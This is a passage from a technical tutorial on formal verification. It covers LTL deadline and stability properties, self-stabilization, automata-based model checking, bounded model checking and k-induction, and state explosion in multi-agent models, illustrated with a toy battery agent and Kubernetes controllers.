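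The definition of a trace also assumes that a system that can take a step eventually takes one, an assumption van Glabbeek and Höfner call progress. Without it, the battery agent could stop at (1,1), and no interesting liveness property would hold of any system. Most real programs make progress, but a proof of liveness for the battery agent doesn't cover a crash unless the model includes one.

### Deadlines

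A user who waits for a payment may not care that it will arrive after finitely many steps. We can set a deadline of k steps by replacing "eventually" with a list:

□(*arrived* → (○*finished* ∨ ○○*finished* ∨ … ∨ ○ᵏ*finished*))

where ○ᵏ stands for k copies of ○. Like the one-step deadline in the section on safety, this is a safety property: if none of the k states after an arrival has a completion, the last of them completes a bad prefix. A program that watches the system can report the violation at that moment, which it could never do for the version without a deadline. The θ = 1 agent with its own processor satisfies the formula for k = 2.

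In a finite model without fairness assumptions, □(*req* → ◇*done*) implies a deadline. If a request waited through more states than the model has, some state would repeat during the wait. The system could then loop forever without completing the request, which would violate the formula. The wait is therefore always shorter than the number of reachable states. The θ = 1 agent has six reachable states, so the limit is five steps, although one step is enough.

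This argument fails when we assume fairness, because the loop may be unfair. In the shared-processor model, the scheduler can run the other program k times before each of the agent's turns. This schedule is fair for every k, but the agent misses a deadline of k steps. To prove a deadline, we need a stronger assumption, for example that the agent gets at least one turn in every five consecutive steps. Two turns then take at most ten steps, so the formula holds for k = 10.

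This number depends on the scheduler, the threshold and what counts as a step, so an engineer has to recalculate it when any of them changes. Steps can also vary in duration, so ten steps may not correspond to a fixed number of seconds unless the model includes a clock. The version without a deadline is more likely to still hold after such changes. Lamport considers the objection that it is useless to know that a program will stop if it may take a billion years. He replies that liveness is a useful compromise, because understanding why a program satisfies it helps to judge whether the program is fast enough, and a program that never stops would miss any deadline. He thinks modelling real time is not worth the effort in most applications.

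It makes sense to use both kinds of formula for a payment agent that people rely on. If the bank's server may be down for more than ten steps, the agent can't guarantee success within ten steps, but it can guarantee an answer, because at the tenth step it can always report that the payment hasn't gone through. The deadline then applies to *succeeded*ᵢ ∨ *failed*ᵢ, and an outage counts as an obstacle. Success remains a liveness requirement, assuming that the server keeps coming back and that the agent or the customer keeps trying.

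## Stability: without input, the system eventually settles

A stability property requires that, once input stops, the system eventually settles and stays settled. An agent can answer every request on time and still violate this property by never settling after the last one. For example, two servers might pass the same job back and forth forever.

### Building the formula

Let s be a condition on single states that describes the settled system, such as e = 3 for the battery agent. For a closed system, which gets no input, the requirement is ◇□s, which means that from some point on, s is true at every step. □s alone would require the system to be settled from the start, and ◇s alone would let it settle for one step and then become unsettled.

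If there is input, ◇□s is too much to ask. On the busy trace the battery never fills up again, although the agent follows its rule perfectly. So we add a premise. Let *in* be true in every state where there is input. Then

□(□¬*in* → ◇□s)

means that whenever input has stopped for good, the system eventually settles. The battery agent's original formula, ◇□¬*req* → ◇□(e = 3), looks different, but the two forms are equivalent:

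□(□¬*in* → ◇□s) ≡ ◇□¬*in* → ◇□s

- From left to right: suppose the left side is true of a trace and input stops for good at state i. Then □¬*in* is true from state i, so ◇□s is true from there too. This means that s holds at every state from some j ≥ i on, which makes ◇□s true of the whole trace.
- From right to left: suppose the right side is true, and take any state i from which □¬*in* is true. Then ◇□¬*in* is true of the whole trace, so s holds at every state from some j on. It therefore holds from the later of i and j on, and ◇□s is true from state i.

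The proof works because ◇□s doesn't depend on any finite beginning of the trace. The longer form still needs its outer □, as the liveness formula does, because without it a system that broke down after its first request would satisfy the formula.

A more tempting mistake is to write □(¬*in* → ◇s), which reads naturally as "if there is no input, the system eventually settles". Two traces show what is wrong with it. On the first, there is never any input, and s is true in every second state. The system never settles, so the formula should be false. On the second, input pauses for one state and then continues for ever, and s is never true again. The formula should be true here, because input never stopped. The battery agent with θ = 1 can produce the second kind of trace:

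(3,1), (2,1), (1,0), (2,1), (1,1), (2,1), (1,1), …

No request is pending in the third state, but the next one arrives a step later and the battery never gets back to 3.

| Formula | No input, s flickers (should be false) | Input pauses briefly (should be true) |
|---|---|---|
| □(¬*in* → ◇s) | true | false |
| □(□¬*in* → ◇s) | true | true |
| □(¬*in* → ◇□s) | false | false |
| □(□¬*in* → ◇□s) | false | true |

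Each missing □ causes one of the two errors, but the third formula is right for a different requirement. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, use □(p → ◇□q) to require that after a stimulus p, the system eventually maintains q permanently, whatever happens next. For example, after a single shutdown command, the motor should eventually turn off and stay off.

### The formula in use

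Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters of machines, relies on small programs called controllers. An operator describes a desired state, such as three running copies of a database, and a controller changes the cluster until it matches the description. Sun, Ma and colleagues, in *Anvil*, state what a correct controller should do as

∀d. □(□*desire*(d) → ◇□*match*(d))

where *desire*(d) is true while d is the current description and *match*(d) is true when the cluster matches d. The input here is a change of description.

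If the description keeps changing forever, the formula is true whatever the controller does. The controller still has to work on each description as if it were final because, as Sun and colleagues point out, it can't predict whether another change is coming. If none comes, it has to bring the cluster into line with the current description. The cluster will therefore come to match any description that stays in place for long enough, though the formula doesn't specify how long that is.

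### Persistence and reactivity

Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy sorts properties by how often something good has to happen. Its four basic classes have these standard forms:

| Class | Form | When p has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | □p | always |
| Guarantee | ◇p | at least once |
| Recurrence | □◇p | infinitely often |
| Persistence | ◇□p | from some point on |

Here p can refer to the past as well as the present ("there has been an approval") but not to the future. Combining safety and guarantee properties with "and", "or" and "not" gives a larger class called obligations. Combining recurrence and persistence properties in the same way gives the reactivity properties, which include every property that LTL can express.

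For a closed system, ◇□s is a persistence property. To place the full formula, we can rewrite its implication as

□◇*in* ∨ ◇□s

so either input keeps coming for ever, or the system settles. This is a reactivity property, and Manna and Pnueli note that no formula in a lower class can express it. Strong fairness, □◇*enabled* → □◇*taken*, belongs to the same class. The response formula □(*req* → ◇*done*) is lower down, in recurrence, because it amounts to requiring that infinitely often no request is still waiting.

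Stability formulas are rare among the templates that engineers can copy. Dwyer and colleagues published 55 specification patterns in 1998, and the documentation of Spot, a set of software tools for LTL, classifies 37 of them as safety, 12 as recurrence, two as reactivity and only one as persistence. But persistence is important inside model checkers. *Model Checking of Linear-Time Properties in Multi-Valued Systems* (Li, Droste and Lei, 2012) describes the standard approach as reducing a complicated property of a system to an invariance or persistence property of a larger system.

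Persistence properties also combine conveniently. One of the equivalences in Manna (2009), in *CS256/Winter 2009 Lecture #5*, is

◇□p ∧ ◇□q ≡ ◇□(p ∧ q)

so if each of ten agents eventually settles, there is a point after which all ten are settled at once. Recurrence has no such rule. Two lamps that take turns are each on infinitely often but never on together.

Both stability formulas are liveness properties. If at least one state satisfies s, we can continue any finite sequence of states α with settled states for ever. The result satisfies ◇□s, and therefore also ◇□¬*in* → ◇□s, so neither formula has a bad prefix. No finite observation can refute either formula, because a system that has switched back and forth a million times with no input could still settle. The same limit applies to the stability experiment on neural agents described later.

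Treating stability separately is still useful. Manna and Pnueli recommend using their classes as a checklist, with the engineer asking for each class whether the system needs a property of that kind and whether the specification already includes it. An engineer who thinks of liveness only as answering requests could easily forget to ask whether the system ever settles.

### The handover pair

The battery agent settles easily because no other agent disturbs it. A second example system has two agents, which hold a and b tasks. Each agent can see both numbers. At each step, if the difference |a − b| is at least a fixed threshold h, the busier agent passes one task to the other. Otherwise nothing changes. For now, no new tasks arrive and neither agent finishes any, so a + b stays the same.

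With h = 1, the agents react to any imbalance, which sounds fair. But if they start with three tasks between them, they get stuck in a loop:

(2,1), (1,2), (2,1), (1,2), …

Let *still* be true when |a − b| < h, so that no task will move. On this trace *still* is never true, so the pair violates ◇□*still*. With four tasks, the pair moves from (3,1) to (2,2) and stays there. In general, the pair settles if the total is even and loops if it is odd, so an engineer who tested only even totals would miss the problem.

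With h = 2, the pair settles from every start. For example:

(7,2), (6,3), (5,4), (5,4), …

To prove it, we can use the difference d = |a − b| as the rank, as in the liveness proof for the battery agent. A handover happens only if d ≥ 2, and it cuts the difference to d − 2, which is still a natural number, so there are at most d/2 handovers. After that, the difference is 0 or 1 and no task moves. With h = 1, the proof fails at d = 1 because passing a task then reverses the imbalance and leaves the rank at 1.

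If new tasks can arrive, each can raise the difference by 1, so the rank no longer falls throughout the run. But the proof still applies after the last arrival, which gives ◇□¬*in* → ◇□*still*.

Whether the pair is stable depends on what we count as settled. With h = 1, it satisfies ◇□(|a − b| ≤ 1) from every start, even on the trace where a task moves at every step. It is therefore stable if we care only about balance, but not if each handover takes time or money. Raising h above 2 reduces the number of handovers but lets the pair settle with a difference of up to h − 1.

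### Closure and convergence

The proof for h = 2 has two parts. If we write *legit* for "the difference is at most 1", they are:

- Closure: □(*legit* → ○*legit*). Once the pair is in a legitimate state, it stays in one.
- Convergence: ◇*legit*. From any start, the pair reaches a legitimate state.

Closure and convergence together imply ◇□*legit*. Closure is a safety property, and we can check it one step at a time, like the second condition for an inductive invariant. Convergence is a liveness property, and proving it requires a rank. If the system has input, closure has to hold only for steps without input.

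The word "legitimate" comes from Dijkstra's *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control* (1974). He considered a network of machines in which each machine can see only its own state and its neighbours' states. A rule determines when a machine has the "privilege" of making a move, and if several machines have it, an outside scheduler picks one. Dijkstra called such a system self-stabilizing if some machine can always move and the system reaches a legitimate state after finitely many moves, whatever state it starts in and whatever the scheduler picks. Every move from a legitimate state must lead to another legitimate state. The paper gives three non-trivial systems of this kind, which answered the open question of whether any could exist.

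The simplest is a ring of machines. In a ring of three, each machine holds a number from 0 to 2. The first machine may move if its number equals that of its left neighbour, the third machine. When it moves, it adds 1 to its number, going from 2 back to 0. Each of the other machines may move if its number differs from its left neighbour's, and it then copies that number. A state is legitimate if exactly one machine may move.

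Start with (0,1,0), where all three may move. If the scheduler picks the second machine, the state becomes (0,0,0), and now only the first may move. The run continues

(0,0,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,0), (1,1,1), (2,1,1), …

and the privilege travels round the ring for ever. Picking the first or third machine at the start would also have led to a legitimate state in one move. The settled ring never stops moving. In fact Dijkstra requires that the system can get from any legitimate state to any other, so the handover pair, which stops, has closure and convergence but does not meet his full definition.

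The proofs for the battery agent covered only runs from a proper initial state. Convergence from every state is a stronger requirement, and it matters because a fault can leave a system in any state. Sun and colleagues describe a controller that sets up a database-like service by creating a network service, then a configuration, then the running copies. The code works if it starts from an empty cluster and doesn't crash. But if the controller crashes after creating the network service, it restarts, finds that the network service exists, skips the configuration step as well, and never creates the configuration.

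A controller that kept crashing forever could never match the desired state. Sun and colleagues therefore assume that any number of faults may happen but that they eventually stop, which gives faults the same role as input in the stability formula. They prove that the environment eventually becomes stable and that, in a stable environment, the controller reaches the desired state from any state it might be in. They verified three Kubernetes controllers this way, with proofs 4.5 to 7.4 times as long as the code.

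Closure and convergence can't prove every true formula of the form ◇□s. Here is the standard example, a system with three states that starts in A:

| State | Is s true? | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | A or B |
| B | no | C |
| C | yes | C |

A trace either stays in A forever or passes through B once and then stays in C. Both kinds of trace satisfy ◇□s. But a set of settled states with the closure property can't include A, because A can lead to B. That leaves only C, and the trace that stays in A never reaches C, so convergence fails.

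The CTL formula ∀◇∀□s, often written AF AG s, is false here for the same reason. It requires every run to reach a state from which s can no longer become false, and a run that stays in A never does. Proving closure and convergence is equivalent to proving this formula. If every run reaches a closed set of settled states, the formula is true. Conversely, if the formula is true, the states from which s can no longer become false form such a set.

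For operators, the difference is whether they can ever stop watching. If ◇□s holds in a closed finite system without fairness assumptions, no unsettled state can occur twice on a trace, by the same looping argument that gave a deadline for requests. This limits the number of disturbances but not when they occur. The system above can stay in A for a year and still pass through B the next day.

### Stability in control theory

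Control engineers use the word "stability" differently. Let y be a quantity that changes over time, such as the temperature of a room, and let y° be its target. As Garlan, D'Ippolito and Tei (2017), in *The 2nd Controlled Adaptation of Self-Adaptive Systems Workshop*, set out, a system is stable if

for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every trajectory that starts within δ of y° stays within ε of y° for ever.

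This is known as Lyapunov stability. Asymptotic stability also requires the trajectories to converge to y°.

LTL can almost express convergence, but it takes infinitely many formulas, one for each bound on the distance from the target. Suppose the target is 0 and y starts at 1 and halves at every step. From the seventh step on, y is below 0.01, so ◇□(|y| < 0.01) is true, and the same holds for any other positive bound. But ◇□(y = 0) is false, because y never reaches 0. The example also shows why a rank has to be a natural number, since a real number can keep falling for ever. Control engineers' version of the rank is the Lyapunov function, which falls along every trajectory as the system approaches its target.

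The condition with ε and δ is different because it compares neighbouring trajectories. It requires those that start close to the target to stay close to the one that stays at the target. Take a system in which y doubles at every step, again with target 0. This system is unstable because, for ε = 1 and any δ > 0, some trajectory starts within δ of 0 and grows past 1. Yet each trajectory, taken as a system of its own, meets the definition. The one that starts at 0 stays there. For one that starts at 0.5, we can choose δ = 0.1, and the condition holds because no trajectory in that system starts within δ of 0.

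No LTL formula can express Lyapunov stability, because such a formula would be true of every doubling trajectory and hence of the whole unstable system. Lyapunov stability is a hyperproperty, which is a requirement on a set of traces as a whole. Another hyperproperty, from computer security, is that a secret must not affect what an outsider can observe. Testing this requires comparing runs with different secrets.

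Garlan and colleagues give an approximation in LTL. They round y to a grid with spacing η, fix particular values of ε and δ, and write asymptotic stability as

|y − y°| < δ → (□(|y − y°| < ε) ∧ ◇□(|y − y°| < η))

They acknowledge that this is weaker than the original. It still requires a trajectory to enter a region and stay there, and it limits how far the trajectory strays before that, but it no longer requires that we can make this limit as small as we like by starting closer to the target. A finer argument with ε and δ wouldn't help on a grid, because if δ is smaller than the grid spacing, the definition applies only to trajectories that start exactly at the target and requires only that they stay there.

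◇□s alone allows any behaviour before the system settles. The temperature could rise far above the target, which control engineers call overshoot, or take a million steps to get there. A □ formula can limit the overshoot, and a deadline can limit the settling time. Garlan and colleagues also observe that some control properties, including stability, make sense only while the inputs are fixed, whereas adaptive systems usually face changing conditions. The premise □¬*in* rules out changes from outside, but a system that changes its own rule may have to settle again, as a later section explains.

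### Settling is not success

A system can be stable without doing anything useful. A crashed system, for example, is usually very stable. The battery agent with θ = 3 is close to this case when it stays in (3,1) for ever, with a full battery and an unserved customer.

The original formula, ◇□¬*req* → ◇□(e = 3), is true of this trace, but vacuously: the request stays pending, so the premise is false. It makes more sense to count only arrivals as input, using the proposition *arrived* from the section on liveness:

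◇□¬*arrived* → ◇□(e = 3)

Now the premise is true, and so is the conclusion. The agent really does settle, just not in a condition that anyone wanted. To exclude this, we have to include the goal in the settled condition:

◇□¬*arrived* → ◇□(e = 3 ∧ ¬*req*)

Sun and colleagues' formula already has this feature, because *match*(d) describes what the operator asked for. A controller that stops too early can't satisfy it.

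For the battery agent, the results for all four thresholds are as follows.

| θ | Battery never flat | Every request done | Settles with a full battery | Settles with a full battery and no request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no |

The θ = 0 agent passes both stability tests even though its battery can run flat before the system settles, because ◇□ constrains only what happens after that point. In the model, an agent with an empty battery can recharge. A real device might not be able to, and would then settle at e = 0.

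## How a model checker tests the three properties

The proofs so far took some ingenuity to find, for example, an inductive condition for safety or a rank for liveness. A model checker needs neither, because it searches the whole model for a trace on which the formula is false.

A model checker cannot test traces one by one, because each trace is infinite and even the battery agent has infinitely many. Vardi and Wolper (1986), in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification (Preliminary Report)*, solved this by translating the formula into an automaton, which reduces the problem to finding a path in a finite graph.

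### An automaton for the violation

An ordinary finite automaton reads a finite sequence and accepts it if the automaton ends in an accepting state. A trace has no end, so a Büchi automaton instead accepts an infinite sequence if some run, or way of reading the sequence, visits an accepting state infinitely often. Vardi, in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, pictures a green light that is on whenever the automaton is in an accepting state. On an accepting run, the light is on infinitely often.

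Since the model checker is looking for a violation, it starts by negating the formula. The negation of □(*req* → ◇*done*) is

◇(*req* ∧ □¬*done*)

which means that at some point a request is pending and from then on *done* is never true. An automaton with two states accepts exactly these traces:

| Automaton state | What it reads | Next automaton state |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ (initial) | anything | q₀ |
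| q₀ | *req* true, *done* false | q₁ |
| q₁ (accepting) | *done* false | q₁ |

When a request is pending and *done* is false, the automaton can either stay in q₀ or move to q₁. If *done* becomes true while the automaton is in q₁, it has no move and that run fails. The automaton accepts a trace if at least one run succeeds, so it accepts if some request is never followed by *done*.

We can't avoid this choice by designing a better automaton. If a request is always pending, the negated formula reduces to ◇□¬*done*, and Vardi proves that no deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the traces that satisfy a formula of the form ◇□p. Suppose there were one. If it reads only states where p is true, it must reach an accepting state after finitely many steps. We then insert one state where p is false and continue with states where p is true. The automaton must reach an accepting state again,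 because the trace satisfies the formula if p stays true from then on. If we repeat this forever, the automaton accepts a trace on which p is false infinitely often, which violates the formula.

A program can translate any LTL formula into a Büchi automaton. Roughly, each state records which parts of the formula the rest of the trace has to satisfy. The expansion laws from the first section determine the transitions, and the accepting states rule out runs in which an "eventually" is never satisfied. A formula with n parts has up to 2ⁿ sets of parts, so the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula.

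The model checker negates the formula before building the Büchi automaton because negation adds only one symbol. It could instead build the automaton for the original formula and then complement it, but complementation can cause a second exponential increase in size.

### The product and the lasso

The next step is to run the system and the automaton side by side. A state of this product is a pair that consists of a system state and an automaton state. At each step the automaton reads the current system state, and both move. For the battery agent with θ = 3, the product has three reachable states:

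| Product state | Possible next product states |
|---|---|
| (3,0) with q₀ | (3,0) with q₀, or (3,1) with q₀ |
| (3,1) with q₀ | (3,1) with q₀, or (3,1) with q₁ |
| (3,1) with q₁ (accepting) | (3,1) with q₁ |

The agent violates the liveness formula exactly when the product has an infinite path that visits accepting states infinitely often. Because the product is finite, such a path must visit some accepting state twice, and the part between the two visits is a loop. Conversely, if we find a path from an initial state to a loop through an accepting state, we can repeat the loop forever to get a violating trace. So the model checker only needs to find this path and loop, together called a lasso.

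In the table, the last state leads back to itself, and the model checker can reach it from the first. The system's part of this lasso is

(3,0), (3,1), (3,1), …

The agent starts with a full battery and no request, a request arrives, and the agent charges its full battery for ever.

With θ = 1, the only reachable state with a pending request that is not done is (1,1). The automaton can move to q₁ there, but the agent's next state is (2,1), where *done* is true, so q₁ has no move. This product has seven reachable states. The only accepting one has no successor, so no loop passes through it, and every trace of the θ = 1 agent therefore satisfies the formula.

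### The loop that violates stability

For stability, the negated formula is

◇□¬*in* ∧ □◇¬s

so input stops for good, but the system is unsettled infinitely often. Three automaton states are enough. The automaton starts in q₀, which reads anything, and at some point it moves on to q₁. From then on it has no move if there is input. It goes to the accepting state q₂ whenever it reads an unsettled state and back to q₁ whenever it reads a settled one. A loop through q₂ therefore contains no input and at least one unsettled state.

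We can try this on the handover pair with h = 1. The model has to be finite, so tasks can't keep piling up. Let the pair start at (1,1), and let at most one more task arrive, at any time. The model checker can then return this lasso:

(1,1), (2,1), (1,2), (2,1), (1,2), …

The new task arrives in the second state, and the third and fourth states form the loop. The second and fourth states both have the numbers (2,1), but only the second has input, so the model needs an extra bit that records whether a task has just arrived. Without it, the model checker couldn't determine whether the loop contains input.

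The pair can also stay at (1,1) forever, but this loop does not violate the formula because *still* is true there. With h = 2, the pair stays at (2,1) after the task arrives, and *still* is true there too. No loop has an unsettled state, so the pair satisfies the formula.

Fairness assumptions add conditions to the loop in the same way. The formula for the shared-processor model in the section on liveness was □◇*runs* → □(*arrived* → ○◇*finished*). Its negation requires *runs* to be true infinitely often, so the loop must include at least one turn for the agent. A loop in which the scheduler runs only the other program is no longer a counterexample.

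### Searching for states and searching for loops

Safety is easier to check. The negation of □(e ≥ 1) is ◇(e = 0). Its automaton moves to an accepting state when it reads e = 0 and stays there whatever it reads next. Every state of the model has a successor, so any path to e = 0 can continue forever, and the automaton will accept it. The model checker therefore only has to determine whether the system can reach a state with e = 0, without looking for a loop.

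Breadth-first search examines the initial states, then the states one step away, then those two steps away, and so on, so the first violating path it finds is as short as possible. For θ = 0, that path is (3,1), (2,1), (1,1), (0,0).

A liveness or stability formula has no bad prefixes, so a path without a loop can't refute it. A model checker can find a loop by starting a separate search from each accepting state and checking whether it returns to that state, but with many accepting states this explores the same parts of the graph repeatedly. Courcoubetis, Vardi and colleagues avoid the repetition in *Memory Efficient Algorithms for the Verification of Temporal Properties* with a method now called nested depth-first search.

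Depth-first search follows one path as far as it can, then backs up and tries the next branch. In the nested version, whenever the first search has explored everything beyond an accepting state and is about to back up from it, a second search starts there and looks for a path back to that state. All the second searches share one set of marks and skip any state already marked. Each state is therefore visited at most twice, once by the first search and once by a second search.

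Sharing the marks is safe because of the order in which the searches run. Suppose the second search from an accepting state f finds nothing, but marks a state on a loop through another accepting state g. A later second search from g would stop at that mark and could miss the loop. Here f can reach g, yet the first search finished with f before g. That is possible only if g, or some state on the way from f to g, was already on the path that led the first search to f. But then f is on a loop too, and the second search from f would have reported it.

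The other standard method divides the graph into strongly connected components, maximal sets of states that can all reach each other. The system violates the formula exactly when some reachable component contains an accepting state and at least one transition. Schwoon and Esparza (2005), in *A Note on On-the-Fly Verification Algorithms*, compared both methods on a protocol by which networked computers elect a leader. In one test, with 111,094 product states, the component-based search found a counterexample after visiting 15,259 states, while even their improved nested search visited 33,128. Nested search takes less memory, only two extra bits per state, but tends to return longer counterexamples.

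The liveness formula □(*req* → ◇*done*) doesn't need either method. Its automaton can't return from q₁ to q₀, so every state on an accepting loop is accepting. Schwoon and Esparza show that a single depth-first search is then enough, because it can report a violation as soon as an accepting state leads back to a state on the current path. They cite a claim by Černá and Pelánek that 95% of the formulas in a well-known collection of specification patterns lead to automata of this kind. The stability automaton is an exception because it can switch between q₁ and q₂ for ever. Checking stability therefore requires a full search for loops.

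### The cost

Both loop searches take time proportional to the size of the product. If the system has |P| states and transitions and the formula φ has length |φ|, the total time is

O(|P| · 2^O(|φ|))

so it is linear in the size of the system and exponential in the length of the formula. Vardi considers this reasonable because specifications are usually short.

The problem is PSPACE-complete, a result for which Vardi cites Sistla and Clarke's 1985 paper, among others. This means that it can be solved using memory polynomial in the size of the input, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved this way. Every known algorithm for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case. The difficulty comes from the formula, since for any fixed formula the problem is about as hard as finding a path in a graph.

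In practice, the size of the system is usually the bigger obstacle. Checking time grows linearly with the number of states, but a model with 100 yes-or-no variables can have 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, and each added agent multiplies that number.

The model checker can construct the product during the search, so if there is a counterexample, it may find it long before it has built the whole product. The lecture slides *Checking emptiness of generalized Büchi automata* use this approach on automata with tens of millions of states. Courcoubetis and colleagues point out that the product may even have fewer reachable states than the system, because the automaton has no move once a trace can no longer violate the formula. An automaton that can always stay in q₀, like the one for liveness, doesn't give this reduction.

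Courcoubetis and colleagues also adapt a technique for saving memory. The search computes a position in a large table from each state and stores a single bit there instead of the whole state. If two states share a position, the search skips the second as if it had already visited it, so it may miss a violation, but it never reports a false one. The researchers describe this method as more a systematic debugging tool than a verification tool.

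### Larger models

Several methods avoid visiting the states one at a time.

**Symbolic model checking** represents whole sets of states by formulas. To check the θ = 1 agent, we start with the set e = 3. Adding the states the agent can reach in one step gives e ≥ 2, and another step gives e ≥ 1. A third step adds nothing, so e ≥ 1 describes exactly the reachable states. The formula would be just as short if the battery had a million levels, though the search might then take about a million steps. Many tools store such sets as binary decision diagrams, which are compressed graphs of Boolean formulas. These diagrams work very well for some models but become too large for others. Symbolic model checking can also find loops, but this takes repeated nested searches and is often much slower.

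**Bounded model checking** looks only for counterexamples up to a certain length k. It writes the existence of such a counterexample as a propositional formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a propositional formula true. Let I(s) mean that s is an initial state, and T(s, t) that the system can move from s to t. For the θ = 0 agent and k = 3, the formula is

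I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ T(s₂, s₃) ∧ (e = 0 in s₃)

The solver finds the run (3,1), (2,1), (1,1), (0,0). With k = 0, 1 or 2 it finds nothing, because the battery can't go flat that quickly.

For liveness and stability, the formula also requires a step from the last state back to an earlier one. The handover pair with h = 1 needs k = 3, with four states and a step from the fourth back to the third.

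If the solver finds no counterexample up to length k, there may still be a longer one. For safety, the check becomes a proof once k is large enough to cover every reachable state. For the θ = 1 agent, k = 2 is enough. In a large model, the necessary k is usually unknown or far too large to check, so bounded model checking is mainly useful for finding errors.

**k-induction** extends bounded model checking to prove safety. Ordinary induction asks whether a bad state can follow one good state. For k-induction we show that

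- the first k states of every run are good, and
- no run of k consecutive good states, starting anywhere, can lead to a bad state.

This can save us from having to strengthen the condition, as we did in the section on safety for the θ = 0 agent with requests at least two steps apart. With k = 3, the original condition e ≥ 1 is enough. The first three states of every run have energy 2 or 3, so we only need to show that no three consecutive states with e ≥ 1 can lead to e = 0. We can do this by working backwards:

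- To reach e = 0, the agent must work in (1,1).
- If the energy was at least 1 in the state before, the agent got to (1,1) by working in (2,1) while a new request arrived.
- Because of the two-step gap, the request in (2,1) can't have arrived in the latest step. It was therefore already pending in the state before that. The θ = 0 agent leaves a request pending only when its battery is empty, and charging an empty battery gives e = 1, not e = 2. So no state can come before (2,1) here.

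A violation can therefore follow at most two consecutive good states, and the proof succeeds at k = 3. If the second condition fails for some k, the result is inconclusive, because the run that breaks it may start in an unreachable state, so we try a larger k. If the unreachable part of the model has a loop of good states with a transition to a bad state, no k will work unless we also require the k states to be all different.

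**IC3**, described in the section on safety, automatically searches for an inductive condition. With enough time and memory, it will find either a proof or a counterexample for any finite model.

All the methods for checking safety can also check liveness and stability if we change the model so that a bad loop becomes a bad state. We add a second copy of the state variables, and at one arbitrary moment the model stores its current state there. Two extra bits record whether any input has arrived since then and whether any state has been unsettled. If the system returns to the stored state with no input and at least one unsettled state on the way, it has completed a loop that violates stability. The original system is stable exactly when the new model can never complete such a loop, and this condition is a safety property. For the handover pair with h = 1, the model can store (1,2) and return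 to it two steps later.

The translation can roughly square the number of states. It also requires a finite model. In a model with infinitely many states, a request can wait forever without any state repeating, for example because a step counter keeps rising.

| Method | Can it prove a property? | Can it refute one? |
|---|---|---|
| Search of all states, one at a time | yes, if every state fits in memory | yes |
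| The same search with one bit per state | no, because it may skip states | yes |
| Symbolic search | yes, if the representation stays small enough | yes |
| Bounded model checking | only if k is known to be large enough | yes, up to length k |
| k-induction | safety only | through its first condition |
| IC3 | safety only | safety only |
| Translation to safety, then IC3 | liveness and stability of finite models | yes |

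### Tools, and what their results cover

SPIN is a long-established model checker for systems of communicating processes. It searches states one at a time and offers the one-bit method for models that don't fit in memory. Holzmann (1997) demonstrates it on a process scheduler for a distributed operating system, a leader election protocol and a protocol that controls the flow of data between two computers.

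The symbolic model checker nuXmv offers binary decision diagrams, bounded model checking and IC3. It can also handle some models with infinitely many states, though it may then fail to reach an answer. TLC checks models written in TLA+, Lamport's specification language. It uses breadth-first search by default, so it returns a shortest run that violates an invariant, and it can also check liveness. It can generate random runs too, which may reveal an error but can't prove that there is none. The battery agent is a very small model for all three tools.

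A successful check shows that the property holds on every trace of the model, under the assumptions in the formula. Whether the property also holds for the running program depends on how the model relates to the program. In the handover model, passing on a task takes a single step. Real software might remove the task from one queue and then add it to the other. If the program crashes between these two steps, the task disappears. The model has no state in which the task is missing from both queues, so the model checker can't report the problem.

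If the model has every trace of the program plus some extra ones, a proof carries over to the program because an LTL formula has to hold on all traces, but a counterexample may be one of the extra traces and not a real error. If the model instead has only some of the program's traces, every counterexample is real, but a proof covers only the part that was modelled. For example, if we had started the handover pair with two tasks and allowed no arrivals, the model checker would have reported that it is stable with h = 1, because the pair loops only when the total is odd.

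Some model checkers, such as Java Pathfinder and CPAchecker, work on the program's code, so no one has to write a separate model by hand. But no algorithm can decide these properties for every program, so such a tool may run out of time or memory or give no definite answer. It still needs a description of everything outside the code, such as when requests arrive and which failures can happen.

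## Systems of several agents

A model of ten battery agents must record the energy and pending request of each one. One agent has eight states, so ten have 8¹⁰ combinations, about 1.07 billion. With θ = 1, each agent reaches only six of its states, but that still leaves 6¹⁰ combinations, about 60 million. Researchers call this exponential growth with the number of agents state explosion.

Clarke, Grumberg and Long recall in *Verification Tools for Finite-State Concurrent Systems* that the first model checkers could handle only a few thousand states. Four battery agents, with 4,096 combinations, would have been near that limit. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) report in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* that symbolic model checkers for multi-agent systems can handle around 10¹⁵ states and beyond. Seventeen battery agents have more than 10¹⁵ combinations.

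### Combining the agents

A model can combine several agents in two basic ways. In a synchronous model, all agents step at the same time. In an interleaving model, one agent steps at a time, in no fixed order, while the others stay as they are. The two models have the same states but different steps between them. A battery agent has at most two possible next states, so a combined state of ten such agents has up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 successors in the synchronous model and at most 20 in the interleaving model.

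The choice between an interleaving and a synchronous model can decide whether a property holds. Suppose two agents with θ = 1 draw on the same battery, which has energy 2, and both have a request pending. In the interleaving model, one agent works and the energy falls to 1, so the other agent charges. In the synchronous model, both agents see an energy of 2 and both work, which leaves the battery flat. If the real agents can act at the same moment, a proof that the battery never goes flat in the interleaving model does not establish this for the real system.

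Many models mix the two. In Kouvaros and Lomuscio's model, some actions belong to a single agent and others require every agent to take part. In *Reconfigurable Interaction for MAS Modelling*, by Abd Alrahman, Perelli and Piterman (2020), agents exchange messages, with one sender at a time. A broadcast goes ahead whether or not any agent is interested, but a multicast waits until every agent connected to the channel is ready. One agent that is never ready can therefore block its whole team for ever. Interleaving also needs the fairness assumptions from the section on liveness, because otherwise the model includes traces on which some agent never gets a turn.

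### Searching fewer states

If ten agents each have one step to take and the steps don't affect each other, the steps can happen in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. These pass through 1,024 different states and all end in the same one. Partial-order reduction tries only one order, with 11 states. More generally, at each state the model checker follows the steps of some agents and postpones the rest. This is sound under four conditions:

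- Whatever the other agents do first, the chosen steps stay possible, and the result is the same in either order.
- If the model checker postpones anything, the chosen steps don't change any proposition in the formula.
- The model checker doesn't postpone a step for ever by going round a loop.
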